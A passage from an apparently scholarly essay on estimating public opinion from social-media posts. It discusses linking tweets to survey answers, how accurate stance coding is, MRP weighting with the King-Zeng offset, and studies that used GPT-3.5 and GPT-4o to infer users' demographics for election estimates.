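Reliability matters most for trends, since a provider can update a model halfway through and produce a change in "opinion" that nobody had.

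The report also lists required disclosures, which AAPOR's members had not yet voted on when it came out. Researchers would have to state which tasks AI performed, describe its role in plain language, and explain whether and how people checked its work. These requirements make sense for a trace study because the scheme counts a model that labels posts as an "analyst". A longer list of enhanced disclosures, meant for reproducibility, applies just as well. It includes the model's name and version, the dates of use, any fine-tuning and any non-default settings.

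The requirement to report the number of human respondents does not fit trace data, because the posts are not survey responses. The closest equivalents are the number of distinct accounts and the number of hand-coded posts. The required items omit the search terms, the removal of automated accounts, and whether the researcher counted posts or people, all of which can change a total by many points. They also omit the number of prompts and models the researcher tried, which Baumann and colleagues want researchers to report in full and preferably fix in advance.

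Under one rule in the report, data that AI has "generated, inferred or modeled" are not research participants, and researchers should not call such data a "poll" or "survey". This rule is harder to apply to labelled posts, because they have human authors and the report's examples are simulated people, such as silicon samples. But if a model has inferred the age, sex and vote of a post's author, the rule's wording seems to cover those inferences too.

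A corrected estimate of 60% opposition still describes only the 100,000 collected posts. Even hand-coding all of them would not remove the selection error, so a good poll could find 45% opposition among the public and both numbers could be correct.

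## Comparing the same people's posts and survey answers

When posts about a policy show 60% opposition and a good poll shows 45%, the people who post may hold different opinions from those who don't, or their posts may not match what they tell a pollster. Linked data can separate these explanations because they include survey answers from both groups, along with the posts of those who post.

In a hypothetical survey of 20,000 residents, 45% oppose a congestion charge and 600 have posted about it. Among those 600, 52% oppose the charge in their survey answers, but coders who read their posts label 60% as opposed. Of the 15-point gap between the coders' figure and the full survey, 7 points come from who posts and 8 from a mismatch between posts and answers. The calculation assumes that everyone who posts lets the researchers see their account, which never happens.

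### How researchers link an account to a survey

The simplest way to link people's posts to their survey answers is to ask respondents for their account names. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) used the COVID States Project, an online survey of about 20,000 Americans per wave, recruited through a commercial survey company. The last page invited respondents to enter their Twitter handle if they had one. Each respondent had a permanent ID, so the researchers could match the handle to that person's answers in every wave. They then downloaded the account's 3,200 most recent tweets and checked for new ones every day.

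Respondents could type anything when asked for their handle, so the researchers removed handles that were just a common first name, handles of companies such as Google, and accounts with more than 100,000 followers. They also dropped handles that several respondents had given, and respondents who gave different handles in different waves. These checks can't detect a plausible handle that belongs to a stranger.

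Linking posts to survey answers also creates a privacy problem that public tweets don't have by themselves. Anyone can search for the text of a tweet and find its author, so quoting a tweet next to a survey answer could reveal how a named person voted. Joseph and colleagues therefore labelled the tweets themselves instead of hiring crowd workers, and published only paraphrases of them. They shared their labels and a small amount of heavily anonymised survey data. Researchers who send linked posts to a company's language model face much the same problem, and would probably need participants' consent to do so.

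### Who agrees

About 14% of respondents gave a valid handle. Many of the others had no account, so fewer than 86% refused. In a talk about the same project, *(Mis)alignment Between Stance in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Shugars (2025) reports about 100,000 respondents between April 2020 and February 2021. They supplied 15,160 valid handles, and 7,943 of those accounts had tweeted. Only 3,323 had tweeted about Donald Trump and 1,338 about vaccines. At these rates, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would include about 33 who had tweeted about Trump and 13 about vaccines, too few to analyse.

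The people who provided handles were not representative of voters. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 60% said they would vote or had voted for Joe Biden and 32% for Trump, while the actual result was 51% to 47%. Some of this gap may come from the online survey rather than from Twitter.

Appel and Haas (2024), in *@Who?*, used five datasets with over 31,000 respondents in total to examine where differences arise between full survey samples and the respondents whose Twitter handles could be validated. People who said they used Twitter differed from the full samples on several social and demographic characteristics. Those who gave a valid handle differed from all self-reported users on some demographics, but there were few systematic differences between these two groups, which suggests that asking for handles adds fairly little bias.

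Other studies have found that people's willingness to link their data varied with their opinions on COVID-19 measures and environmental costs. Linked data can therefore contain too few opponents of a policy, even after weighting by age and education.

Requiring consent could also make posts look more accurate than they are. Someone who says one thing online and another in private has a reason not to let a researcher compare the two. The people who agree may therefore be unusually consistent. If so, posts and survey answers would differ more among all users than among those who agreed.

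Surveying Twitter users lets researchers study the effect of who posts without seeing any posts. *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample* (Pollard, Robbins and Griswold, 2026) tested whether weighting could balance a probability sample and a nonprobability sample of Twitter users. Both groups answered survey questions, so this design cannot measure the gap between people's posts and their survey answers, which requires data linking the two.

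### Stance labels for 1,129 people

Joseph and colleagues chose four targets: Trump, face masks, COVID-19 vaccines and lockdowns. They first sorted each respondent's survey answers into "pro", "anti" or "neutral". For Trump, "anti" meant the respondent had voted or intended to vote for Biden, and "neutral" meant they were unsure. People were pro-vaccine if they had been vaccinated or said they were extremely likely to be, and anti-vaccine if they said they were extremely unlikely to be. For masks, the researchers combined answers about whether masks work and whether the respondent wore them. For lockdowns, they averaged answers to four questions, on staying home, closing businesses, cancelling large events and limiting restaurants to takeaway.

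For each target, the researchers divided the people who had tweeted about it into nine groups, by survey stance and by how often they tweeted. They drew up to 40 people from each group and one tweet from each person. The resulting sample had 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people, some of whom appeared under more than one target. This kept prolific users from dominating the sample and gave each survey stance roughly equal numbers.

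Five of the authors labelled about 570 tweets each. Two coders labelled each tweet independently, and a third settled disagreements. The coders also recorded how confident they were, reserving "very confident" for tweets that stated a position outright. The comparison with the survey included only tweets for which neither coder had chosen "not at all confident".

The table gives the coders' recall for each survey stance and their precision for each label, treating the survey answers as correct. The precision figures exclude the neutral cases.

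| Target | Survey stance: pro / neutral / anti | Recall, pro | Recall, anti | Precision, pro | Precision, anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32% / 8% / 60% | Lower | Nearly all | Over 90% | About 75% |
| Masks | 66% / 18% / 15% | Nearly all | Lower | About 70% | Over 90% |
| Vaccines | 43% / 44% / 14% | Nearly all | Lower | About 70% | Over 90% |
| Lockdowns | 60% / 37% / 3% | Nearly all | Nearly all | Below 90% | Over 90% |

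People whom coders labelled anti-vaccine almost always gave an anti-vaccine answer in the survey, but so did about 30% of those labelled pro-vaccine. The pattern was the same for masks. About a quarter of those labelled anti-Trump had chosen Trump in the survey.

One-sided errors like these bias estimates of overall support. In an invented sample of 100 vaccine supporters and 100 opponents, suppose coders label 95 of the supporters and 41 of the opponents as pro-vaccine. Then 30% of the pro-vaccine labels are wrong and 92% of the anti-vaccine labels are right, close to the reported figures. Measured support is 68%, although true support is 50%.

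Precision also depends on the mix of people in the sample. Among survey respondents who took a side, vaccine supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one. With 300 supporters, 100 opponents and the same error rates, only 13% of the pro-vaccine labels would be wrong, and measured support would be 82% when true support was 75%. So the 30% figure isn't an estimate of the error rate for Twitter as a whole.

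### Undecided people and ambiguous tweets

The coders did worst with neutral respondents. Recall for them was near zero on all four targets, even though 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines. Totals based on these labels would include hardly any neutral people.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tweet once they have made up their minds, and that Twitter's social norms discourage them from expressing the hesitation they will admit to in a survey. That is plausible, but the study's design also contributed. The researchers told coders to mark tweets without a clear stance as "not at all confident" and then excluded those tweets, removing most of the ones that could have counted as neutral before making the comparison.

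The survey categories were also rather broad. Someone who was "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated counted as neutral, as did someone who somewhat approved or somewhat disapproved of all four lockdown measures. A coder who correctly noticed a mild leaning would therefore be marked wrong.

Many tweets didn't contain enough information for coders to label them confidently. When both coders were very confident, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.9 on every target, according to Shugars. At least one coder was very confident about 72% of the mask tweets, but only 39% of the lockdown tweets. On the lockdown tweets where neither coder was very confident, alpha was 0.40.

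Stance on lockdowns was difficult to label because lockdowns affected so much of daily life. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, mostly from exhausted parents. One person had retweeted a claim that staying at home with children is more stressful than going to work. A parent could agree with that and still support closing schools. Joseph and colleagues conclude that stance labels will be unreliable for policies with so many parts, however good the method is.

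### Changes of mind and the pull of the platform

Most of the tweets came later than the survey answers. The researchers asked most of their mask questions in May and June 2020, but tweeting about masks rose sharply in July, when masks had become a partisan issue. They asked about vaccines while companies were still developing them, but most of the vaccine tweets were about people getting their shots. Some respondents who had said they were extremely unlikely to get vaccinated evidently changed their minds, so their survey answers and tweets could both have been accurate at the time.

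To test whether changes of mind fully explained the mismatch, the researchers used people who had taken the survey more than once. If these were the only cause, a tweet and a survey answer two months apart should match about as often as two survey answers two months apart. Two survey answers matched substantially more often, whatever the interval, so something other than time must contribute to the mismatch. The test can't identify what it is, because people answering the same question twice will also be more consistent than a coder trying to work out their opinion from one tweet.

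When labels and survey answers conflicted, the label was consistently more liberal (against Trump, or for masks, vaccines and lockdowns). Twitter's users leaned left, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that this affected which opinions people were willing to post. For example, a Trump voter with mostly liberal followers might share a joke about Trump but not mention voting for him.

Wrong handles would produce the same pattern, though. If a vaccine opponent typed in a stranger's handle, the coders would probably see a tweet in favour of vaccines, since most of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated. Careless survey answers would have a similar effect. The coders may also have been too quick to read unclear tweets as liberal. The evidence that people held back their real opinions is therefore suggestive but not strong.

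The timing results count against a common argument for using posts, that they capture changing opinion better than surveys do. The surveys recorded individuals' views while they were still deciding, and their tweets mostly came afterwards. Signals other than the text can also go out of date. Early in the pandemic, one respondent retweeted a pro-mask message from Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida. A few months later Scott was mixing pro-mask and anti-mask messages, so a retweet of him no longer meant the same thing. A program that infers stance from whom people retweet would need to take the date into account.

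### A ceiling on what human labels can show

These results limit what researchers can learn by scoring a language model against human coders. In the invented sample of 200 people, the coders matched the survey answers of 154, or 77%. A model that copied the coders exactly would score 100% against their labels but would still mismatch the survey answers of 23% of the people.

A model that doesn't always match the coders could be more or less accurate than one that does. If it agrees with them on 180 of the 200 people, it scores 90% against human labels, whether the 20 disagreements correct the coders' mistakes or add new ones. But it classifies 87% of people correctly if all 20 are corrections, and only 67% if all 20 are new mistakes.

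Checking models against people's own survey answers matters more as models improve. A model that reads a person's entire timeline might infer that a cheerful tweet about a relative's vaccination came from someone who has always refused vaccination. Coders who saw only that tweet would label its author pro-vaccine, and the model's better answer would count as an error. Only the survey answer from the tweet's author could show that the model was right.

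Statistical correction with hand-coded posts also can't do better than the coders, who reach 68% in the invented sample. To correct for the rest of the gap, researchers would need survey answers from a random sample of the people whose posts they are studying.

### Whether posters can stand in for people who agree with them

Mao Li and Frederick Conrad, survey researchers at the University of Michigan, use language models to study public opinion through posts. Li's 2026 dissertation, *The Expressed Public*, develops tools that infer who is posting and what stance they take, with a confidence level for each inference. It then tests whether people who post can stand in for members of the public who share their opinion.

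Whether people who post resemble silent people with the same opinion is a separate question from whether posts give the right total. If 5% of the people who oppose a congestion charge post about it, and they resemble the other opponents, their posts can show why people oppose the charge, even if they are not a reliable measure of how many do. But if most of the posters are taxi drivers and most of the silent opponents are parents who drive their children to school, the posts will misrepresent the reasons too. Researchers would not detect this by checking that the stance labels and the total are correct.

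Li found that participation is selective and driven by events, and that platforms from Bluesky to Truth Social behave as distinct publics. So a result from one platform or one week may not hold for another.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Who Talks to Whom*, show how much political discussion can differ between platforms. They collected posts containing "Biden" or "Trump", and the surrounding conversations, from Bluesky, Truth Social and the largest Mastodon server. The data covered May 30 to June 30, 2024, when juries convicted both Trump and Biden's son Hunter. They used language models to help assess users' political leanings. Most Truth Social users supported right-leaning or pro-Trump positions. Moderate voices were central to discussion on Bluesky, and Mastodon had a wide mix of views, with frequent exchanges between opposing sides.

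| Platform | Users | Reply links between users | Users with no reply links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon (main server) | 18,635 | 48,438 | 10.7% |
| Bluesky | 138,027 | 827,337 | 24.9% |
| Truth Social | 206,097 | 1,570,746 | 0.8% |

Pooling the platforms wouldn't produce a balanced sample of the public. Truth Social would supply 57% of the users and 64% of the reply links because more people there were discussing the two candidates that month. The study provides evidence about who posts where, but without survey answers from these users, it can't test whether they meant what they wrote.

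An earlier paper, *Tracking Census Online Self-Completion Using Twitter Posts* (Li and Conrad, 2025), compared posts with behaviour. It sorted the users behind nearly two million retweets about the 2020 US census into official agencies, advocates and sceptics. Only the activity of the advocates, who passed on official messages, significantly predicted increases in the share of people completing the census online, even though sceptics were the largest group. The comparison used totals, so it can't show whether individual sceptics filled in their forms.

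In *Persona-Based Simulation of Human Opinion at Population Scale*, Li and Conrad (2026) had a language model infer a person's profile from their public posts. The profile covered traits, such as personality and general beliefs about the world, and included a written account of the person's values and experiences. A model then answered survey questions as that person. The researchers compared the simulated answers with people's own answers from the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, a probability sample of US adults. Profiles based on posts reproduced people's answers more faithfully than profiles that gave only demographics, and the simulated answers varied more like human answers.

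This suggests that posts contain information about a person's opinions beyond what age, sex and education would predict. But demographics are a weak baseline, because people of the same age and education often disagree. A method can predict opinions much better than demographics do and still be wrong about a large share of people. The method also works only for people who post enough to profile, who may not resemble everyone else.

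### Poor measurement or a different opinion

A mismatch between a person's posts and survey answers can mean that the posts measure opinion badly, or that posts and surveys measure different things. Joseph and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Coders perceive the attitude that someone chose to express in a post, while a survey records how people describe their own attitude when a researcher asks. Joseph and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary and neither as the best. Li's dissertation likewise treats social media as a measure of political expression with its own uses, rather than a flawed substitute for surveys.

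The idea that people have a separate public self has some merit, since public statements have effects of their own. If half of the people who praise a policy online privately dislike it, their praise may still influence neighbours and politicians. But much of the mismatch between posts and survey answers in the 2021 study looks like ordinary error. The coders saw only one tweet per person, often posted months after the survey, and they frequently disagreed about what the tweets on lockdowns meant. It would be a mistake to treat all of the mismatch as evidence of a separate public self.

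If the mismatch between posts and survey answers comes from poor measurement, it should shrink when researchers use more posts per person, posts from the same week as the survey, and only posts that state a position outright, whereas a gap should remain if people really do express something different in public. Researchers could also show respondents their own tweets and ask what stance they had meant to express. Rejecting the coder's label would suggest a coding error, while accepting it after giving the opposite answer in the survey would suggest a real difference between public and private opinion.

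Better language models can misread fewer posts, and a model given years of a person's posts may recover some opinions that no single post states. But when someone deliberately posts the opposite of what they think, a model that reads the post correctly will still get their private opinion wrong.

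## Reweighting social-media users to match a population: the 2020 US election

People who post on social media would be an unrepresentative sample even if every post reflected what its author thought. Pollsters often adjust badly unbalanced samples using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The most thorough attempt to apply MRP to posts read by a language model estimated how each US state voted in the 2020 presidential election.

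### How MRP works

Suppose that 1,200 residents of a city have posted about a congestion charge. Of the 900 under 45, 540 support it (60%). Of the 300 who are 45 or older, 100 support it (33%). Altogether, 640 of the 1,200 posters support the charge, or 53%.

But people under 45 are three-quarters of the posters and only 40% of the city's adults. Poststratification estimates support separately in each group, then combines the groups in their true proportions:

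0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 44%

With two groups, simple averages are good enough. A researcher who also wants to adjust for sex, education, income, district and past vote will have thousands of types of person, and most types will contain one poster or none. This is why MRP includes a multilevel regression, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. A simplified version of the calculation is

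estimate = (*n* × group average + *k* × overall average) / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of posters in the group and *k* depends on how much groups differ. If groups typically differ from the overall average by about 10 percentage points, *k* is about 25. When four out of five posters in a group support the charge, the estimate for that group is about 58%, because five people are weak evidence. When 400 out of 500 do, it is 79%.

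The full regression estimates an effect for each trait and adds the effects up, so a type with no posters still gets an estimate, based on posters who share its age group, sex or district. The researcher then multiplies each type's estimate by the number of people of that type in the stratification frame, adds up the results and divides by the population. Doing the same with only one district's rows gives an estimate for that district.

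### Posters who differ from others of their type

MRP assumes that posters and non-posters of the same type have the same opinions on average. Suppose instead that, in the example, supporters in both age groups are one and a half times as likely to post as opponents, and that true support is 50% among younger adults and 25% among older ones, or 35% overall. Younger adults have one supporter for every opponent, but younger posters have 1.5, so support among them is 60%. Older adults have one supporter for every three opponents, but older posters have 1.5, so support among them is 33%.

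In the figures the researcher saw, weighting by age corrects for the surplus of young people and lowers the estimate from 53% to 44%. The other 9 points of error remain. The researcher could reduce them by also weighting by a trait that explains why supporters post more, such as not owning a car, but would need to know that trait for every poster and for the whole population.

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) was an early success for MRP. It used a daily poll that ran on the Xbox gaming console for the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. According to Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, an account by one of the researchers, the poll collected over 750,000 responses, only 7% of them from women. After adjustment with MRP, the estimates were in line with those of leading forecasters, who had combined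 hundreds of ordinary polls. Even 7% of the sample was more than 50,000 responses, plenty for estimating how women would vote. The respondents also stated their own sex, age and voting intention, so the researchers did not have to infer them.

The Xbox project also shows how posters and non-posters of the same type can differ. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than how people intended to vote. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) therefore adjusted the Xbox answers for party affiliation as well as demographics, to show how much of the apparent movement came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. A purely demographic frame treats a Democrat and a Republican of the same age, sex, education and state as interchangeable.

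### From Twitter accounts to survey rows

In a December 2025 manuscript, Cerina and Duch applied MRP to people who had not answered any questions. *Royal Society Open Science* published it in March 2026 as *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*.

From July 24 to November 3, 2020, the researchers collected English-language tweets containing "Trump" or "Biden". They searched around the centre of every congressional district to cover the whole country, and got about 3 million tweets from 492,539 users. Each day in October, they drew a random sample from the users who had posted at least ten of these tweets, 4,459 people in total. A second, larger sample consisted of all 30,154 users who had posted at least five, including at least one in the last month. Both samples exclude anyone who mentioned the candidates only once or twice, so they probably overrepresent people with strong political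 interests.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then estimated each user's characteristics. In one prompt, it inferred the user's state from their stated location. Another prompt contained the user's name, profile description and last ten tweets (five for the larger sample), along with headings such as age, sex, ethnicity, education, household income, 2016 vote and 2020 vote. The model had to choose the most likely option under every heading, even when the tweets contained no clue. Cerina and Duch shuffled the headings for each user because a model that has just written "college degree" may be more likely to write "Democrat" next.

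The labels cost less than a cent per user. By comparison, Cerina and Duch estimate that the American National Election Study (ANES), a long-running academic survey, costs more than $70 per respondent. Twitter's data was free in 2020, but X now charges for it.

The stratification frame had 117,844 rows, one for each combination of state, sex, ethnicity, age group, college degree, income band and 2016 vote, with an estimated number of people in each. It came mainly from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey doesn't record votes, so Cerina and Duch added the 2016 vote by statistical modelling.

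This part of the frame looks wrong in places. In the extract printed in the paper, Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64 without a degree, in households earning $50,000 to $75,000, include about 198 Trump voters and 110 Clinton voters, although Black voters in Alabama overwhelmingly chose Clinton. That ratio of 1.8 to 1 matches Alabama's overall result, so the frame seems to give every type of person in a state the same split of past votes. The state's total can still be right, but I would not trust estimates for groups within a state.

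The regression also used facts about each state, including its 2012 and 2016 results, its shares of white, evangelical and college-educated residents, and its COVID-19 deaths.

### The King-Zeng offset

The Twitter sample leaned heavily towards Biden. Among the 3,537 users whose 2020 vote both GPT-3.5 and human workers labelled, GPT-3.5 classified 2,134 as Biden voters and 1,009 as Trump voters. That gives Trump 32% of the two-party vote in the sample, compared with about 48% in the election.

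Cerina and Duch expected ordinary MRP to fail on such a sample, because how people vote affects whether they are on a platform at all. They corrected for this with a method that Gary King and Langche Zeng published in 2001 for studying rare events. The method starts from the fact that the odds of an opinion among posters equal its odds in the population, multiplied by how much likelier its holders are to appear in the data. In logarithms, which the regression uses,

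log-odds among posters = log-odds in population + log[(*n*₁/*N*₁) / (*n*₀/*N*₀)]

Here *n*₁ and *N*₁ are the numbers of people who hold the opinion in the sample and in the population, and *n*₀ and *N*₀ are the numbers who do not. The last term is the offset, which the researcher includes when fitting the regression and leaves out when making predictions. This removes the bias from over- or under-sampling people who hold the opinion.

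In the congestion charge example, supporters are 1.5 times as likely to post as opponents, so the right offset is log 1.5. Dividing the odds among younger posters (1.5) by 1.5 gives 1, or 50% support. Dividing the odds among older posters (0.5) by 1.5 gives a third, or 25%. Combining the two groups gives the true figure of 35%.

The difficulty is that *N*₁, the number of supporters in the population, is what a poll is supposed to find out. Cerina and Duch took it from FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls, using its national estimate for each party averaged over the days of the campaign.

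The correction can be wrong even when the national figure is exactly right. If the researcher in the example knows that true support is 35%, the formula gives (640/0.35) / (560/0.65), or 2.12, instead of 1.5, because younger people both post more and support the charge more, and the formula treats the whole imbalance as an effect of opinion. The corrected estimate is then 28%, 7 points too low, whereas the ordinary MRP estimate was 9 points too high. The formula is exact only if people with the same opinion are equally likely to post, whatever their type.

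Cerina and Duch tested the offset on 150 simulated populations of a million people, each choosing among three options. They compared MRP on samples distorted by online selection with MRP on random samples. The distorted samples produced more bias than the random ones, but the offset reduced the difference from 9.3 points to 1.5. It also reduced the difference in root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, from 8.4 points to 2.8. Coverage of the 90% intervals was still 15 percentage points worse than with random samples, compared with 44.5 points worse without the offset.

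The simulation was a favourable test because it generated the kind of selection that the offset is meant to correct. Even so, online selection reduced the correlation between estimated and true support across areas by 0.088 without the offset and by 0.079 with it. The offset moves every area's estimate in the same direction, so it can correct the overall level of support but does little to show which areas have more support than others.

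### Where GPT-3.5 and human workers disagreed

To check the labels, Cerina and Duch paid 2,492 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the users in the ten-tweet sample. The workers saw the text given to the model, along with profile pictures and the dates of the tweets.

For the 2020 vote, GPT-3.5 and the workers chose the same option for 81% of users. One chose Biden and the other Trump for only 90 of the 3,537 users. They disagreed far more about who would stay at home. The workers put 354 users in that category and GPT-3.5 put 366, but only 71 users were in both groups.

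Agreement on personal traits was worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerina and Duch (2023) report that agreement on household income was not significantly better than chance. In the later analysis, systematic disagreement on education was about as common as systematic agreement.

The disagreements also ran in particular directions. Cerina and Duch estimated how the make-up of 1,000 users would change if GPT-3.5 replaced one of two human labellers who agreed closely with each other:

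| Category | Change per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Household income over $100,000 | +590 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | +303 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | +159 |
| Aged 18 to 44 | −402 |
| College graduate | +183 |
| Voted Democratic in 2016 | −264 |
| Did not vote in 2016 | +190 |

The top income band gained 590 people, so GPT-3.5 must have put at least 59% of users in it. But the 2020 vote breakdown did not change significantly.

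Nobody knows the users' real incomes or ages, and the workers were guessing too, so the comparison can't show which labels were wrong. But the two sets of labels can't both be right, and a figure as high as 59% suggests that the model's labels reflected crude assumptions about who uses Twitter.

Newer models may do better. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only a username on X and let them look up the account. They compared the models' guesses with what 1,384 survey participants had said about themselves, and report moderate to high accuracy. This is stronger evidence than agreement with crowd workers, but the categories were broad. One age group covered everyone from 25 to 64, which Cerina and Duch's frame divides into four groups, so a model could do very well on this test and still put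 many people in the wrong row of the frame.

### How wrong traits damage the weights

Reweighting a good sample can make its estimate less accurate if people's traits are misjudged. Suppose half of a city's adults have high incomes, and 40% of them support a policy, while the other half have low incomes, and 60% of them support it. A sample of 500 people from each group would correctly show 50% support without weighting.

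Now suppose a model labels 300 of the 500 low-income people as high-income. The "high-income" group then has 800 people, of whom 380 (47.5%) support the policy. The "low-income" group has 200, of whom 120 (60%) support it. The researcher gives each group half the weight to match the frame, and estimates support at 53.75%. The 200 people correctly labelled low-income each count as 2.5 people, and the other 800 each count as about 0.6.

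Past vote matters more than income because it predicts the next vote so well, but it is hard to infer from current tweets. Someone who voted for Trump in 2016 and now tweets in favour of Biden looks much like someone who voted for Clinton. Suppose the two parties tied last time and a tenth of Republican voters have since switched, so the Democrat now leads 55% to 45%. If the model labels every switcher as a past Democrat, everyone labelled a past Democrat supports the Democrat, and everyone labelled a past Republican supports the Republican. Weighting the two groups equally to match the last result then gives another tie and hides the swing.

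GPT-3.5 did not make this mistake consistently, since it labelled many Biden supporters as non-voters in 2016. In the 2023 version, Cerina and Duch tentatively attribute part of the method's success to its 2016 labels, because they matched the actual change between the two elections better than the workers' labels did.

That raises the possibility that the model was using what it knew about the result, since its training data ran to September 2021, ten months after the election. Cerina and Duch consider it far-fetched that a model labelling users one at a time would adjust its answers to reproduce the final totals, though they don't rule it out. The same model, with the same knowledge, did much worse on the five-tweet sample, which gives their view some support. But a model could still benefit from post-election text about which kinds of people had moved towards which candidate. Estimates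 made before an election avoid this problem, as in the 2024 poll reported in *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025).

### How close the estimates came in each state

The main test was the margin between Trump and Biden in the 50 states and Washington, DC. The errors in the table are in percentage points. Each party's vote changed by different amounts in different states, and the last column gives the share of that variation that the estimates explained. The first five rows all use MRP with the offset.

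| Source of the estimate | Average error | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Non-uniform swing explained (Democratic / Republican) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, GPT-3.5, 10 tweets | 5 towards Biden | 6 | 65% | 22% / 45% |
| Twitter, GPT-3.5, 5 tweets | 9 towards Biden | 10 | 14% | 18% / 22% |
| Twitter, human labels | 9 towards Biden | 11 | 47% | 13% / 8% |
| Survey of the workers themselves | 0 | 9 | 84% | 1% / 30% |
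| ANES | 0 | 3 | 100% | 61% / 56% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 4 towards Biden | 5 | 88% | 62% / 61% |
| Uniform swing with the true national result | 1 towards Trump | 3 | None given | 0% / 0% |

Cerina and Duch conclude that their estimates are on par with FiveThirtyEight's. That is a fair description of the ten-tweet version's typical error, which was 6 points, compared with 5 for FiveThirtyEight. This accuracy is remarkable for a sample in which Trump had less than a third of the two-party vote.

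The intervals were much less successful. They should have contained the result in about 46 of the 51 contests but did so in about 33 (65% coverage). One likely reason is that the regression treats GPT-3.5's guesses as facts. Coverage was far worse for the larger sample, at about 7 of the 51 contests. As in Meng's analysis of big data, having nearly seven times as many users narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. The model also had fewer tweets per user in the larger sample, so its labels were probably worse.

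The human labels produced the largest error, although 94% of the users in the human-labelled sample were also in the ten-tweet sample that GPT-3.5 labelled. Cerina and Duch think the workers got tired, since each had to read ten tweets, fill in a long list of traits and answer a survey of their own. The workers also expected too many people not to vote, which made the turnout estimate 7 points too low.

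### What the tweets added

All of these methods used information that did not come from tweets. The effect of this information is clearest with ANES, a good survey with few respondents in most states. Its raw answers missed the state margins by 17 points, but after modelling they missed by 3. Some of the accuracy of the Twitter estimates must therefore also come from past election results, the frame and the national polls.

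The uniform swing adds the national change since 2016 to each state's 2016 result. It is a useful benchmark because it uses no information about individual states in 2020. With the true national result, its error was 3 points, half that of the ten-tweet estimates. The correlation of 0.99 between the Twitter estimates and the real state margins is less impressive than it sounds, because states voted much as they had in 2016 and the uniform swing also reached 0.99.

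This benchmark has an unfair advantage because it uses the true national result, which nobody knows before an election. A fairer version would use the same national polls as the offset. The 2023 version of the paper reports that FiveThirtyEight's final national margin was 4 points too favourable to Biden. Shifting every state in the uniform swing 4 points towards Biden would change the average error from 1 point towards Trump to 3 points towards Biden, and the root mean squared error to about 4 points. This rough calculation from rounded figures suggests that a forecaster with the 2016 results, a national polling average and no tweets would have done at least as well as the Twitter poll.

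The tweets contained some information about where opinion had moved. Non-uniform swing is the part of a state's change that differs from the national change, so an estimate that assumes uniform swing explains none of it. The ten-tweet estimates explained 22% of it for the Democrats and 42% or 45% for the Republicans (the paper gives both figures). FiveThirtyEight's estimates explained just over 60% for each party.

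These percentages are squared correlations, so they can be high when estimates get the pattern of changes right but the sizes wrong. That is how the Twitter estimates could explain part of the swing and still have larger errors than a method that explained none of it. The 22% and the 42% can't be attributed entirely to the tweets, because the regression also included each state's region, education levels and religious make-up. To measure what the tweets added, Cerina and Duch would have needed to compare their estimates with a forecast that used the same polls and state data but no tweets.

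It is hard to tell exactly how much the national figure from the polls mattered, because the results include no Twitter estimate without the offset. The ten-tweet sample overstated Biden's national margin by 3.8 points, almost the same as FiveThirtyEight's error of 4.0. But the same offset method overstated his margin by 8.5 points with the five-tweet sample and understated it by 0.3 points with ANES. The national figure pulls the estimate towards the polls without making it match them, and the close match in the ten-tweet sample may be partly luck.

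Cerina and Duch also compared daily changes over the last 30 days of the campaign. The ten-tweet estimates correlated with FiveThirtyEight's national average at 0.83 for Biden's support, but only 0.20 for Trump's. Neither correlation means much, because the polls barely moved. Trump's average stayed between 41.8% and 43.4%. The estimates based on ANES, which almost exactly matched the final result, correlated with the average at −0.74 for Biden.

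### Using the method without an election

Elections suit this method unusually well because there are plenty of national polls, past results for every state, and millions of people saying online whom they support. Cerina and Duch say that other subjects need an equivalent to the polls, which they call a prevalence anchor, such as an older representative survey or a well-founded prior estimate. Their stated goal is to produce estimates for small areas when a national figure already exists or is easy to get. They warn that researchers who leave out the offset and estimate the national figure from posts do so "at their own peril".

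A city that wants to know whether its residents support a congestion charge would therefore need to run a poll first. With 1,000 respondents, the poll would give a decent citywide figure but include only about 30 people from each of 33 districts. Social-media posts could then help estimate how support varies between districts, if enough residents of each district post about the charge and a model can infer where they live. People may post too little about taboo or dull subjects for any weighting to help.

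## A live test: polling X users during the 2024 US election

Cerina and Duch estimated the 2020 vote long after the election, using a model whose training data might have included the result. During the 2024 campaign, Cerina ran five polls of X users with a newer method, PoSSUM, and published the estimates as he went. PoSSUM is a protocol for surveying social-media users with language models that can process images as well as text. The five polls covered 4,982 users between August 15 and October 26.

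Cerina used a version of GPT-4o whose training ended in October 2023, nine months before Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, so its training data could not have included the election result. The regression also left out the national polling figure that Cerina and Duch had used to correct their 2020 estimates.

### Finding the users

Each poll began with searches for posts from the previous seven days. One search combined the names of all the candidates, from Harris and Donald Trump to the Libertarian Chase Oliver. Separate searches of equal size for each candidate would have overrepresented supporters of minor candidates.

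People who post about candidates follow politics more closely than most, so Cerina gave equal weight to searches for topics trending in the United States. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, which reported the first two polls on October 15, 2024, shows that these topics included football teams, video games and a new iPhone.

Cerina then discarded unsuitable accounts. He dropped users who gave no location and those he had already polled recently. He then used GPT-4o to judge whether each remaining account belonged to a real person and whether that person lived in the United States.

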